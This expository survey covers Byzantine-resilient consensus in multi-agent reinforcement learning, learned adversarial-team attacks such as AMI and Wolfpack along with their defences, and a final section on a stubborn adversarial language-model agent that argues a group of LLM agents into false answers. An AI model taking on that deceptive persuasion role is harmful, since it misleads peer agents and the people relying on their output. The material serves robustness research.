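Even a fully connected group of n agents is only n/2-robust, rounded up, because when the group is split in two, the smaller part can contain half the agents. Meeting the (2F + 1) condition therefore takes at least 4F + 1 agents, or five for a single adversary. The Byzantine generals needed only four, but they exchanged messages in a more elaborate way.

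### From single numbers to parameter vectors

The agents that a single adversary captured in the 2021 attack exchange whole lists of parameters, and no list is obviously the largest or smallest. Figura, Lin, Liu and Gupta discuss two ways round this in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* before proposing their own. The first is to find a point that is certain to lie among the honest agents' lists, but the number of honest agents needed grows with the number of adversaries multiplied by the number of parameters. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) adds that earlier work offered no efficient way to compute such points. The second, which takes less computation, is to discard the extreme values of each parameter separately, as Wu and colleagues did for decentralised learning in 2021.

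Trimming each parameter separately can produce a combination that fits no agent's rewards. In an example from Figura, Lin and colleagues, three honest agents learn the team's average reward in a world with two equally common states, s = 0 and s = 1. Agent i receives i − 4s, so the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1. The agents fit the formula λ₁ + λ₂s, for which the correct parameters are 2 and −4. A fourth, adversarial agent always sends 5 and −10. The honest agents discard the highest and lowest version of each parameter, yet in the simulation their estimate for state 0 rises above 3, more than any of them receives in that state.

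By calculation, the estimate settles at about 3.5 − 6s when learning steps are small and weights are equal. The adversary always sends the highest λ₁ and the lowest λ₂, so the honest agents also discard the lowest λ₁ and the highest λ₂ among their own values. They then combine the remaining λ₁ and λ₂ values, even though these come from different agents. Each parameter stays within the range of the honest messages in any one round, but the errors all point in the same direction and add up over many rounds.

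The repaired algorithm exploits the fact that all the agents use the same features. Each learning step moves an agent's parameters along the current feature vector f by the step size α times its estimation error, so a neighbour that knows f and α can recover the error from the message. Agent i computes

ε_ij = f·(λ̃_j − λ_i) / (α‖f‖²)

where λ̃_j is the list that agent j sent and λ_i is agent i's own list before the update. If the two agents agreed beforehand, ε_ij is exactly agent j's error, and otherwise it is an approximation. Agent i applies W-MSR to these single numbers, averages the survivors, and moves its own parameters along f by α times that average. It does the same for its critic.

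Each receiver reduces the adversary's parameters to one number, however many it sends. In the example, suppose the honest agents hold the correct parameters, the state is 0 and α is 0.05. The honest agents' errors are then −1, 0 and 1. The adversary's list gives an error of (5 − 2)/0.05 = 60, equivalent to claiming a reward of 62, and every honest agent discards it. In the simulation by Figura, Lin and colleagues, this method avoids the overestimate. The adversary can still distort the average, as the 10 did among five agents, but it can't assemble a false reward function from separate parameters.

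### What the guarantee promises

The proof requires a network that is (2F + 1)-robust at every step and contains at most F Byzantine agents. The paper's abstract gives the limit as F per neighbourhood, but its formal assumption applies the limit to the whole network. The estimates must be linear, the rewards must be bounded, and the learning steps must shrink in the usual way. The Byzantine agents may send anything, but their policies in the environment must settle and must change more slowly than the honest agents' estimates.

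Under these conditions, the honest agents agree on their critics and reward estimates, which converge to a bounded neighbourhood of the values that fit the honest agents' average reward. The honest agents' policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum for the honest team.

The proof gives an expression for the size of the neighbourhood, but designers can't compute it in advance because it depends on which messages the agents end up discarding. Lee and Panagou call the size generally difficult to characterise. Trimming enlarges the neighbourhood by unbalancing the weights, so that some honest agents' rewards count for more than others', and this effect grows as those rewards get further apart.

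A model with one number per agent illustrates the size of the error. Four fully connected honest agents receive rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each takes a small step towards its own reward before applying W-MSR with F = 1. An adversary always sends a very large number. The agents rewarded with 1, 2 and 3 then average only one another's estimates and settle at 2, and the remaining agent follows them, although the correct answer is 1.5. If the rewards were 0, 10, 20 and 30, the group would settle at 20 instead of 15.

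When all honest agents receive the same reward, the neighbourhood shrinks to a single point, and false messages do no lasting harm. But agents with identical rewards have little need to share reward estimates. The original algorithm was designed for teams with very different private rewards, and the guarantee is weakest for those teams.

The honest agents look for the best policy given the adversary's continued actions, so if the adversary parks in a narrow passage, they learn a policy for a blocked passage. The theorem bounds the effect of the adversary's messages, but not of its physical actions. It also does not bound how far the nearest local optimum is from the best policy overall.

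### Four trials on the grid

Figura, Lin and colleagues tested a neural-network version on the 6-by-6 grid from the original attack, again with five agents. They trained the agents for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, with F set to 0 or 1, and averaged five runs of each case. In one case, all the agents cooperate. In the rest, one agent is greedy and repeats the original attack, or is faulty and sends constant parameters, or is strategic and tries to lower the other agents' rewards.

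With F = 0, the honest agents performed poorly under all three attacks. With F = 1, they learned near-optimal policies even against the strategic adversary. When everyone cooperated, the two settings gave nearly identical returns, so trimming barely reduced the team's returns in this task. The paper reports returns only as curves, which show a clear recovery but don't give the exact remaining loss.

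The trials go beyond the proof because the adversaries kept changing their policies, which the theorem does not allow, and the estimates were neural networks. The features in a neural network's hidden layers change as it learns, so the agents do not share a fixed f to project onto. The algorithm uses projection only in the output layer and trims the hidden layers parameter by parameter, the method that failed in the two-state example. The trials suggest that the algorithm can work despite this weakness, but there is no guarantee for this combination of projection and trimming.

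### Later algorithms and their assumptions

In September 2026 Lee and Panagou proved that agents can reach exactly the estimates they would have learned without an attack, if the attacker controls links instead of agents. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, who pass on copies. A receiver accepts a set of parameters only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes. In a network with three hubs, at least three routes of one or two links connect any two agents. An attacker that can alter one transmission per step leaves at least two true copies and creates at most one false copy, so a threshold of two is safe. Two agents either both accept each other's parameters or both reject them, which keeps the weights balanced.

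This method drops the assumption that the attacker's behaviour settles down, and allows the network to change over time. Designers can also check whether a network meets the method's condition in time that grows with the cube of the number of agents. Checking r-robustness is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it for large networks.

In exchange, Lee and Panagou assume that every agent is honest. The greedy agent from the original attack would pass their test because it sends the same parameters to everyone, so all the copies match. Their algorithm protects against corrupted messages but not against an insider that ignores the others.

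They compared it with earlier methods in a simulation of ten agents forming a circle around a landmark. With one or two altered links, agents using the new method matched the reward of a team that was not under attack. The projection method, as published by Ye and colleagues, settled at a visibly lower reward, as did trimming by parameter, even though the networks were (2F + 1)-robust. This is independent evidence that the neighbourhood can matter in practice, but the trial covers only the link attacks the new method was designed for.

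An earlier paper, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), shows how a small error in estimated values can lead to a wrong decision. Ten robots learned which pair to send to each of six tasks while an attacker corrupted one link with values of 10,000. Robots that trimmed extreme values chose the wrong pair for four of the six tasks, while robots that checked for matching copies chose correctly every time. In this version, the check requires at least 3F + 1 copies and a denser network.

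Other researchers still allow hostile agents and accept an approximate result. In a 2026 paper on drone swarms, Gong and colleagues combine projection with trimming. According to Lee and Panagou, that method still needs a (2F + 1)-robust network and adversaries whose policies settle, and converges only to a neighbourhood. A 2025 method by Fang and colleagues avoids the robustness condition by relying on a trusted central coordinator, which brings back a single point of failure. Medhi and colleagues (2023) use a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists, but do not prove convergence and assume that the adversaries do not work together.

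Lee and Panagou cite a 2024 result by Hairi and colleagues that learning optimal policies is generally impossible when some agents are Byzantine, so exact recovery from hostile agents may not be possible. For example, an adversary can invent a reward and then follow the algorithm faithfully. Its messages are identical to those of an honest agent that really receives that reward, so the other agents cannot know whose rewards belong in the average.

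### What the filter costs

The number of extra links can be large. Among ten agents, the hub design uses 24 of the 45 possible links for F = 1 and 35 for F = 2. Yuan and Ishii (2022) show in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* that agents can manage with fewer links if they relay messages over several steps, but this increases the traffic on each link. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) points out that some networks cannot be rewired at all, and that most studies do not describe what happens when a network falls short of the required robustness.

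The same paper notes that designers have to estimate the number of adversaries in advance. An estimate that is too low can remove the protection entirely. Suppose two of five fully connected agents always report 10, and the estimate, F, is 1. Each honest agent then discards one 10 and averages in the other. Starting from 0, the three honest agents move to 2.5, then to about 4.4, and eventually approach 10. An estimate that is too high requires more links and discards more honest information. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks*, instead set the limit as a fraction of each agent's neighbours. This suits networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others, but designers still have to choose the fraction.

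The filter also discards extreme values whether they come from hostile or honest agents. Suppose four delivery robots each lose 1 unit of reward by waiting at a passage, and a fifth gains 10 when they wait. Waiting gives the five robots an average gain of 1.2. With F = 1, the four robots discard the fifth robot's estimate as extreme, the team's estimate settles at a loss of 1, and the robots learn not to wait.

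## Adversarial minority influence: a learned attack on teams in games, simulated robots and a real swarm

Protocols that discard extreme values work on the numbers that agents send one another. In many trained teams, agents send no such numbers and instead respond to what they see the others do. A hostile member can therefore influence its teammates through its behaviour, without sending any false values for them to discard. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one team member to act so that the others would respond by cooperating badly. They named the attack adversarial minority influence (AMI), after the term from social psychology.

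### What the attacker controls and knows

AMI is a test-time attack, so the honest agents, which Li and colleagues call victims, keep their policies fixed. The attacker controls one member of the team and can make it take any available action. The attacker can't choose which member it controls, alter what the honest agents observe, or see their rewards or policy parameters. The honest agents don't need to communicate with one another.

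The attacker has much more information in training than in deployment. In training, it has access to the full state of the environment and receives a reward for the harm it does. It also records the honest agents' actions and trains a network to predict them. Once deployed, the attacker acts only on the history of its own local observations.

Li and colleagues call the attack practical because the attacker never needs to see inside the honest agents. The attacker does need to train against them, either in a simulator with working copies of the agents or through long access to the real team. The team's operators have both, and Li and colleagues suggest that they use AMI as a test before deployment. An outsider would find it harder to get either. Li and colleagues suggest that an outsider might join a shared computing cluster as a worker, drive a car among autonomous ones, or hijack an existing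 team member.

Earlier attacks on cooperative teams altered what an agent observed. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lin and colleagues trained a policy to pick harmful actions for one team member, then distorted that member's observations so that its own network would choose those actions. Attacks of this kind usually need the target's parameters and control of its observations. Against a self-driving car, the attacker would have to change individual pixels in the camera image at every moment. A more recent attack, in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reduced a team's reward and win rate in the battle game StarCraft II by distorting the observations of one of its five units. Like any other participant, an AMI adversary changes what its teammates observe only by acting where they can see it.

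### Opponents that win by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can defeat a trained agent using only permitted actions. The experiments used two-player games between simulated humanoid robots, in which one player wins only if the other loses. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps, and a normal blocker stopped it in 47 percent of games. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial blocker for 20 million steps. It never learned to stand up, but it won 86 percent of games by lying on the ground in contorted positions.

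Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of games, so looking unfamiliar was not enough to make the runner fail. To test whether the sight of the adversary caused the failure, Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's observation of the blocker at a typical starting position. The runner then won 99 percent of games against the adversary, but it lost more often to a normal blocker, which now won 78 percent. The adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, since it rarely stopped a runner that could not see it move.

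Because the victim's policy is fixed, an attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and learn by ordinary trial and error. AMI relies on this too, but attacking a team is harder for two reasons. First, the honest agents respond to one another as well as to the adversary, so it is hard to tell which changes in their behaviour the adversary caused. Second, a poor action by one honest agent may do no lasting harm if its teammates can make up for it.

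Gleave and colleagues deliberately studied only games without cooperation, on the grounds that even the best policy in a cooperative game may be exploitable. Teammates have to rely on one another to some extent, so a hostile member can do some damage however well the others play. This makes the evidence for AMI harder to interpret, since a team may score badly just because it lacks a useful teammate.

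### Separating influence from conformity

AMI adds a bonus for influence to the adversary's reward. Li and colleagues derive it from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let a be the adversary's current action and b an honest agent's next action, and let c stand for the current state and the honest agents' current actions. Then

MI(a; b | c) = H(b | c) − H(b | a, c)

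where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain choice has an entropy of 0. H(b | c) is the uncertainty about the honest agent's next action for an observer who doesn't know what the adversary did, and H(b | a, c) is the uncertainty for one who does.

Mutual information is high when the honest agent follows the adversary, but also when the adversary predicts what the honest agent will do. Suppose an honest agent goes left or right depending on a light that both agents can see but that c does not include. An adversary that reads the light and moves the same way gets a full bit of mutual information without influencing anyone. This is the easier way to get the bonus, since the honest agents' policies are fixed and only the adversary is learning.

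Li and colleagues trace the problem to the term −H(b | a, c), which is highest when the adversary's action a reveals most about the honest agent's next action b. They call this term majority influence, because it rewards the adversary for conforming to the majority. They drop it and keep H(b | c), which they call minority influence. To compute it, they predict the honest agent's response to each action the adversary might choose and average these predictions over the adversary's policy. The adversary then gains nothing by matching its action to what the honest agent is about to do.

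### What entropy alone misses

The remaining term does not measure influence either. Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and the adversary goes left half the time. One honest agent copies the adversary's last action, and another ignores the adversary and chooses between left and right at random. Both honest agents go left half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. H(b | c) is therefore the same for both, even though the adversary completely controls the copier and has no effect on the other agent. The term that Li and colleagues dropped distinguishes them, because the adversary's action reveals exactly what the copier will do and nothing about what the random agent will do.

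Entropy even falls to 0 when the adversary uses its control to always go left, because the copier always goes left too. An adversary rewarded for entropy would try to make its teammates' behaviour as unpredictable as possible, which may hurt the team but does not steer it towards a particular outcome.

In the final version, Li and colleagues reward the adversary for moving each honest agent towards a chosen target action. When the actions are discrete, the score is minus the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target distribution that gives the chosen action a probability of 1 and the others 0. This equals −2(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the target action. With two actions and "left" as the target, the measures compare as follows.

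| Honest agent | Adversary | Entropy | Mutual information | Score for target "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the adversary | Left half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Copies the adversary | Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts at random | Left half the time | 1 bit | 0 | −1 |
| Acts at random | Always left | 1 bit | 0 | −1 |

With a target, the adversary can improve its score against the copier by going left, but nothing it does changes its score against the random agent. The useful information is how the score changes with the adversary's behaviour. The score alone can mislead, because an honest agent that always went left, whatever the adversary did, would also give a score of 0. Over a longer period, an adversary could also get the bonus by creating situations where its teammates would choose the target actions anyway.

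This measure, which retains little of the original mutual information, is essentially the predicted probability that the honest agents will do what the attacker wants. That makes it a reasonable training signal for an attack, but a high score does not prove that the adversary influenced anyone.

### Choosing the targets

The target actions have to harm the whole team, and the action that looks worst for one agent at one moment may not do that. AMI therefore trains a second agent, which Li and colleagues call the targeted adversarial oracle, to choose the targets. At every step in training, the oracle uses the global state to propose a next action for each honest agent. The honest agents never receive these proposals, which affect only the adversary's bonus. The oracle's reward is the damage to the team, so it learns which targets lead to damage when the adversary pursues them. It gains little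 from a target that the adversary can't bring about, so it also learns to set more ambitious targets for agents that are easier to sway.

The adversary learns from the combined reward

r + λI

where r is its basic reward for harming the team, I is the sum of the scores for all the honest agents, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Suppose the predictor gives three honest agents probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 of taking their target actions. Their scores are −0.2, −1 and −1.6, so I is −2.8. With λ at 0.1, the adversary's reward for that step is 0.28 lower than r, and it can recover part of this by making the targets more likely.

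Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary plays a batch of episodes with the honest agents, while the oracle proposes targets.
2. The predictor learns from these episodes how the honest agents respond.
3. The oracle updates its policy using r.
4. The adversary updates its policy using r + λI.

The oracle and the adversary both learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. After training, the attacker needs only the adversary's policy.

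Li and colleagues prove that both learners' value estimates converge if there are finitely many states and actions. The proof's equations average over given policies, so they show that each learner can correctly evaluate those policies. They don't show that two neural networks that keep changing together will find the most harmful attack, so the evidence for AMI is experimental.

### Twelve simulated tasks

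Li and colleagues tested AMI on six StarCraft battles and six tasks in which several agents control the joints of a single simulated robot. They trained the honest agents with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In the battles, the adversary's reward rose with its own side's losses and fell with the enemy's. In the robot tasks, it rose as the robot's forward speed fell. They compared AMI with the method of Gleave and colleagues, two later adversarial-policy methods, and an observation attack that Li and colleagues adapted to let it control its agent's actions freely. AMI did better than all four in 10 of the 12 tasks, with five random seeds for each task.

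They examined one battle of ten units against eleven. Under the adversarial attack, the honest units split into two groups, and the first met the full enemy force while the second was still on its way. The enemy killed the first group, then turned on the second. The honest units also spread their shots over many enemies. Good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, because a damaged enemy keeps shooting until it is dead.

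The oracle's proposals fit this behaviour. Early in the battle, it proposed that two units go north while others were going east, and that another go back west or stand still, which would delay their arrival. Later it proposed that three units each attack a different enemy. Its targets were also more consistent for the two units that the adversary influenced most than for a third that was harder to sway. But the adversary also moved towards the enemy to get itself killed, which deprives the team of a unit without influencing the others.

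Li and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered, using one battle and one task with a cheetah-like running robot. Restoring the majority-influence term weakened the attack in both. On the running robot, the attack with this term did worse than the method of Gleave and colleagues, which has no influence bonus. Using plain mutual information as the bonus also often did worse than using no bonus, and the results got worse as its weight increased. This supports the argument that mutual information rewards the adversary for conforming. Replacing the targets with entropy also weakened the attack, as the two-action case suggests it would.

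The exact formula for the score mattered less than the weight λ. This is partly expected, because one of the alternatives tested was p, and for discrete actions the score −2(1 − p) differs from p only by a scale factor and a constant. Among the values of λ tested from 0 to 10, the best was 0.1 for the battle and 1 for the running robot, and larger weights did worse. An attacker therefore has to tune λ for each task, which takes more training runs against the same honest agents.

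### Ten robots in a room

Li and colleagues also tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots, called e-puck2, in an indoor arena. The robots started at random positions and had to gather in one place, a task called rendezvous. It resembles the consensus problems described earlier because the robots have to agree on a location and each responds to where the others are. One robot was the adversary, and its reward increased with the distance between the robots. All the robots learned their policies in simulation and kept them fixed in the arena.

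In ten trials per method on the real swarm, AMI's adversary earned on average 5.43 more reward than the best alternative. Its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant (p < .05). The adversary's reward doesn't directly measure how badly the gathering failed.

Photographs of the final positions show that under the other attacks, the adversary drove away and the nine honest robots gathered as usual. Under AMI, one honest robot joined the adversary instead of the group. Ten robots form 45 pairs. One robot standing apart from the rest separates 9 of those pairs, and two standing apart together separate 16, so an adversary rewarded for distance gains a good deal by luring one honest robot away.

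The adversary blocked full agreement but did not steer the swarm, since the other eight robots still met. The photographs show only one trial per method, so we can't tell from them how often the adversary lured a robot away.

### Influence or a missing teammate

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that Li and colleagues do not establish whether the honest agents fail because the adversary influences them or merely because they have lost an ally. In the 2025 paper's experiments, just making one team member act at random sharply raised the failure rate.

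The comparison with other attacks answers part of this objection. Those attacks also deprive the team of a member, so that loss can't explain why AMI does more damage. But AMI's adversary could simply be better at sabotage. In the simulated robot tasks, all the agents control the same body, and an adversary can slow it by moving its own joint the wrong way. Li and colleagues did not compare AMI with a random or missing team member. They also did not test the honest agents with the adversary hidden from them, as Gleave and colleagues had tested the runner. The photographed rendezvous trial is their best evidence of influence, because losing one robot would not explain why another stopped beside the adversary.

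The experiments are also narrow because every team learned with MAPPO and the adversary was always the team's first agent. The honest agents' policies stayed fixed, so the results give little evidence about teams that can learn from being attacked.

### Training with a possible traitor

A team trained only with honest members has no reason to learn to doubt them. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) therefore trained teams in which any member might be an adversary. Each episode starts by randomly assigning every member a hidden type, honest or adversarial, with at most one adversary. If there is an adversary, a learned policy replaces its actions, and its teammates have to infer its type from what it does.

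Some earlier robust training methods prepared agents for the average case over all possible traitors, which can leave them easy to mislead. Suppose following a teammate gains 10 if it is honest and loses 20 if it is hostile, while ignoring it gains 2 either way. If one teammate in four is hostile, following gains 2.5 on average, so an agent that knows only these odds always follows, and a traitor can always mislead it. An agent that also uses the teammate's past behaviour can do better. It ignores the teammate if it puts the chance of hostility at 60 percent, because following would lose 8 on average, and follows if it puts the chance at 5 percent, because following would gain 8.5 on average.

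The agents form these beliefs with a neural network that learns to estimate the types from the episode's history. The training program has access to the true types and uses them to correct the network. The adversary learns faster than the team, so the team always practises against an adversary that is nearly as harmful as it can be.

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, an agent that keeps updating its beliefs does at least as well as one that relies on the initial odds, because its beliefs converge to the truth. But real episodes end much sooner, and an adversary that acts exactly like an honest agent until the decisive moment gives its teammates no evidence before then.

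They tested the method in a simple matrix game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft battle, attacking each team member in turn. Against adversaries trained to do the most harm, the teams came close to the highest reward achievable under attack in all three tasks, and matched teams that knew the true types. With no adversary present, the teams cooperated about as well as ordinary MAPPO teams. They also tested the teams with random teammates, distorted observations and adversaries trained against different teams. Averaged over all kinds of attack, the new method outperformed the alternatives by 5.81 percent in the matrix game, 5.88 percent in food gathering and 25.45 percent in the battle.

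The battle also bears on the objection about missing teammates, because it sets four units against three. If one of the four turns hostile, the honest units still face equal numbers. Teams trained with the new method still got close to the full reward, so losing a member did not force them to fail. Less robust teams did fail, and recordings show their units responding to the adversary. In one recording, the adversary moved down the map and drew two honest units out of the fight, leaving the third to face three enemies. In another, the adversary advanced and two damaged units fell back as if help had arrived, leaving a weaker unit exposed to enemy fire.

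These adversaries were trained with the simpler method that Gleave and colleagues introduced. The trials support the general claim that a hostile member can mislead its teammates, but they do not show that AMI's influence bonus is the best way to do it. They also did not test the defence against AMI.

### Attacks that spread to the helpers

A team can learn to protect a member under attack. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this response. The attacker overrides one member's action for a single time step. Over the next three steps, it overrides the actions of the members that would otherwise help the first one, for example by healing or shielding it.

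The attacker finds the helpers using the value function that the team learned in training. It calculates how much each member's value estimates for its own actions would change in response to the first override, and selects the members with the largest changes. A separate network predicts the next states of the game, which lets the attacker attack when it expects the greatest total loss of value.

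Wolfpack's attacker is far more powerful than AMI's. It reads the team's value function and can change which members it controls, whereas an AMI adversary always controls the same member and has no access to the internals of the others. This makes Wolfpack more useful as a stress test or a training opponent than as a model of an intruder.

Lee and colleagues used Wolfpack attacks for training in a method they call WALL. They started with teams trained with QMIX, a common method that combines the members' individual value estimates into one for the team, and continued training them under attack. The table gives average win rates, in percent, over six StarCraft battles. The single-target attackers and ROMANCE, a defence trained against them, come from earlier work by Yuan and colleagues.

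| Team | No attack | Random overrides | Learned single-target attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The averages combine battles with very different results. In a battle with eight units, the Wolfpack attack cut ordinary QMIX's win rate from 97.6 percent to 11.4 percent, while WALL still won 83.6 percent of the time under attack. In a battle with three units on each side, ordinary QMIX still won 84.4 percent of the time under attack. Lee and colleagues found that WALL's teams had learned to support attacked units with units that the attacker had left alone.

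WALL beat ROMANCE even against the attackers ROMANCE had trained with, so its robustness extends beyond the Wolfpack attack. But all of these attacks override actions for only a limited number of steps. Lee and colleagues did not test an agent that stays adversarial, so the 93.4 percent result does not show how well a WALL team would perform against an AMI adversary.

Earlier work gives a reason for caution about any defence of this kind. Gleave and colleagues retrained victims against a specific adversarial policy, and the victims learned to beat it. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that could beat the retrained victims. It physically obstructed its victim instead of confusing it, so the retraining had at least removed the original weakness.

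Training against an opponent that keeps learning may help. *Learning to Contest* (2026) examines teams in which some members free-ride on the others' cooperation. Its measure of exploitation, ρ, approaches 1 as free-riders lose their advantage. Teams trained against a fixed free-rider had a ρ of 1.8 to 2.2 when they faced a new one that had learned to exploit them. This fell to about 1.2 to 1.5 when the free-riders used in training learned alongside the team. Three ways of organising that joint training gave about the same result.

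A lone free-rider also did better than a coalition. In teams of six that had trained with up to four free-riders, a single one reached a ρ between 1.13 and 1.60. With two or more, ρ was close to 1, because there was less cooperation left to exploit. This gives an adversary a reason to act alone if it wants to profit from the team, but not if it wants the team to fail.

### Which member to attack

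AMI always took over the first agent, which may not have been the most damaging choice. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Li, Mao and colleagues searched for the agents whose loss would do the most harm in systems of 50 to 400 agents. An attacker cannot try every group of agents, because there are too many. For example, there are more than 10^139 ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000. The attacker would also have to train a new adversarial policy for each group to measure the harm.

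Their method estimates the harm from records of the system's normal operation. It learns a value function for each agent that includes a penalty for possible attacks:

(ε + ξ + εξ) × ‖Q‖

Here ε measures how far the attacker controls this agent, from 0 to 1, and ξ is the share of the whole system under the attacker's control. ‖Q‖ is the overall size of the values the agent assigns to its actions. The ε term accounts for the loss when this agent turns hostile, the ξ term for the effect of hostile agents elsewhere, and the product for the two together. The attacker then adds agents to its list one at a time. It can either pick the agent with the largest predicted loss or train a selector that also accounts for how later choices will combine with earlier ones.

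Li and colleagues checked the estimates by training actual adversaries for various selections of agents. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.97 in a simulated battle and 0.91 in a task where taxis look for passengers. In 17 of 18 tests, at least one version of the method did more damage than all five alternatives. In a battle with 144 agents, 18 of them hostile, the system's reward averaged 731 when the attacker chose those 18 at random. The best alternative reduced it to 650, and the trained selector to 505. With 8 hostile agents out of 64, the gap was small, 298 against 282, and the rewards from random choices varied by more than that from run to run.

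In the battle, the most damaging agents to lose were those at the front, which fought most often. In the taxi game, the most damaging were those near the centre of the map, where most passengers were. A hostile taxi also hurt others by blocking their way to the centre. Targeting the agents with the most neighbours did not work well, although such agents can have the most influence in plain averaging. An agent in the middle of the crowd has many neighbours but rarely meets the enemy, so losing it does the team little harm.

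## A stubborn agent in a network of language models

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found that a modest extension of plain averaging closely tracks how language models' beliefs change from round to round of a discussion, even though the models exchange arguments and no formula sets how much weight they give one another. The researchers used this extension to predict when a single agent that never gives way can take over a group, and tested the predictions on six language models.

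The attack happens at test time. The attacker controls one agent's instructions and can order it to defend a false answer, but can't rewrite the other agents' instructions, add or remove links, or send messages out of turn. The attacker knows the rules of the discussion and the group's general purpose, but not the layout of the network or the other agents' initial beliefs.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen equation

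Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the equation in 1990 as a model of how people revise their opinions. Here, agent i's belief b_i is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, and s_i is the belief it holds before it hears from anyone else. In each round, the belief changes to

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

The first term pulls the agent back towards its initial belief, and γ_i, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly. In a language model, this attachment to the initial belief may come from training or from the agent's instructions. The second term keeps part of the agent's current belief, and α_i sets how much. The third adds the neighbours' beliefs, where w_ij is the share of agent i's attention that goes to agent j, and these shares add up to 1.

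Suppose γ is 0.1 and α is 0.5. An agent first gave an answer a probability of 0.2 and now gives it 0.4, while its neighbours' weighted average is 0.8. The agent's new probability is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.56.

When γ is 0, the equation reduces to the DeGroot averaging model, with a weight of α on the agent's own value. A high α slows an agent's movement but doesn't limit how far it can drift from its initial belief. An agent with a positive γ moves part of the way back to its initial belief in every round. The partially stubborn agents that Ghaderi and Srikant studied follow a similar rule. In their example, only one agent was partially stubborn, and the whole group converged to its initial belief. Here, the honest agents are also drawn back to their own initial beliefs.

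### Where the group settles

Suppose every agent hears every other, the honest agents are identical, and they all start with a probability of 0 for some false answer. The adversary stays at 1. Each honest agent gives the adversary a weight of w and divides the remaining 1 − w among the other honest agents. Since the honest agents start alike, they stay alike, and a single number b describes them all. It stops changing when

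b = (1 − γ)αb + (1 − γ)(1 − α)[w + (1 − w)b]

Let k = (1 − γ)(1 − α)w, which is the adversary's pull in one round. Collecting the terms in b gives (γ + k)b = k, so

b = k/(γ + k)

If γ is 0 and k is above 0, then b is 1 and the adversary captures the group completely, as it did in plain averaging. Any attachment to the initial belief prevents complete capture. With illustrative rather than measured values of 0.1 for γ and 0.5 for α, an adversary in a group of five has a w of 1/4, which makes k 0.1125 and b about 0.53. In a group of ten, w is 1/9 and b is about 0.33. Extra honest agents therefore change where the group ends up, whereas in plain averaging they only delayed the capture.

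The adversary's influence also depends on its position in the network. In a star network, one agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), and the leaves exchange messages only with the hub. An adversary at the hub has each leaf's full attention, so w is 1 and b is 0.82 for any group size. An adversary at a leaf has to persuade the hub first, in competition with all the other leaves. Abedini and colleagues prove that, with three or more agents who keep some attachment to their initial beliefs, an adversary is strongest at the hub of a star, weaker in a fully connected network, and weakest at a leaf.

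### Six models, two hundred questions

Abedini and colleagues ran discussions with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. They used 100 everyday multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 questions from ToolBench, which asks for the right software tool for a request. Groups had four, six or eight members, including one adversary. Each agent first answered alone, then took part in ten rounds of discussion. In every round it gave its reasoning, answer and a probability for each option.

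The adversary received a randomly chosen wrong answer and instructions to present it as its own opinion and rebut any agent that disagreed. Other instructions specified how persuasive and agreeable each agent should be.

One ToolBench request was to send a text message and check the balance of a messaging account. All five honest agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash, began with the correct tool, SMS_v2. The adversary, at a leaf, argued that the obvious name was a decoy and the right tool was petFood. The hub switched to petFood after one round and the remaining leaves after two. The group stayed unanimous until the end.

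The main measure of attack success is the share of honest agents' answers that start out correct and end up wrong, counting only questions that the honest agents all get right when no adversary is present. The table compares the measured averages for groups of six with the honest agents' average belief in the false answer, calculated with the illustrative values of γ and α.

| Adversary's position | Calculated belief, 6 agents | Calculated belief, 10 agents | Calculated belief, 100 agents | Measured attack success, 6 agents |
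|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected group | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

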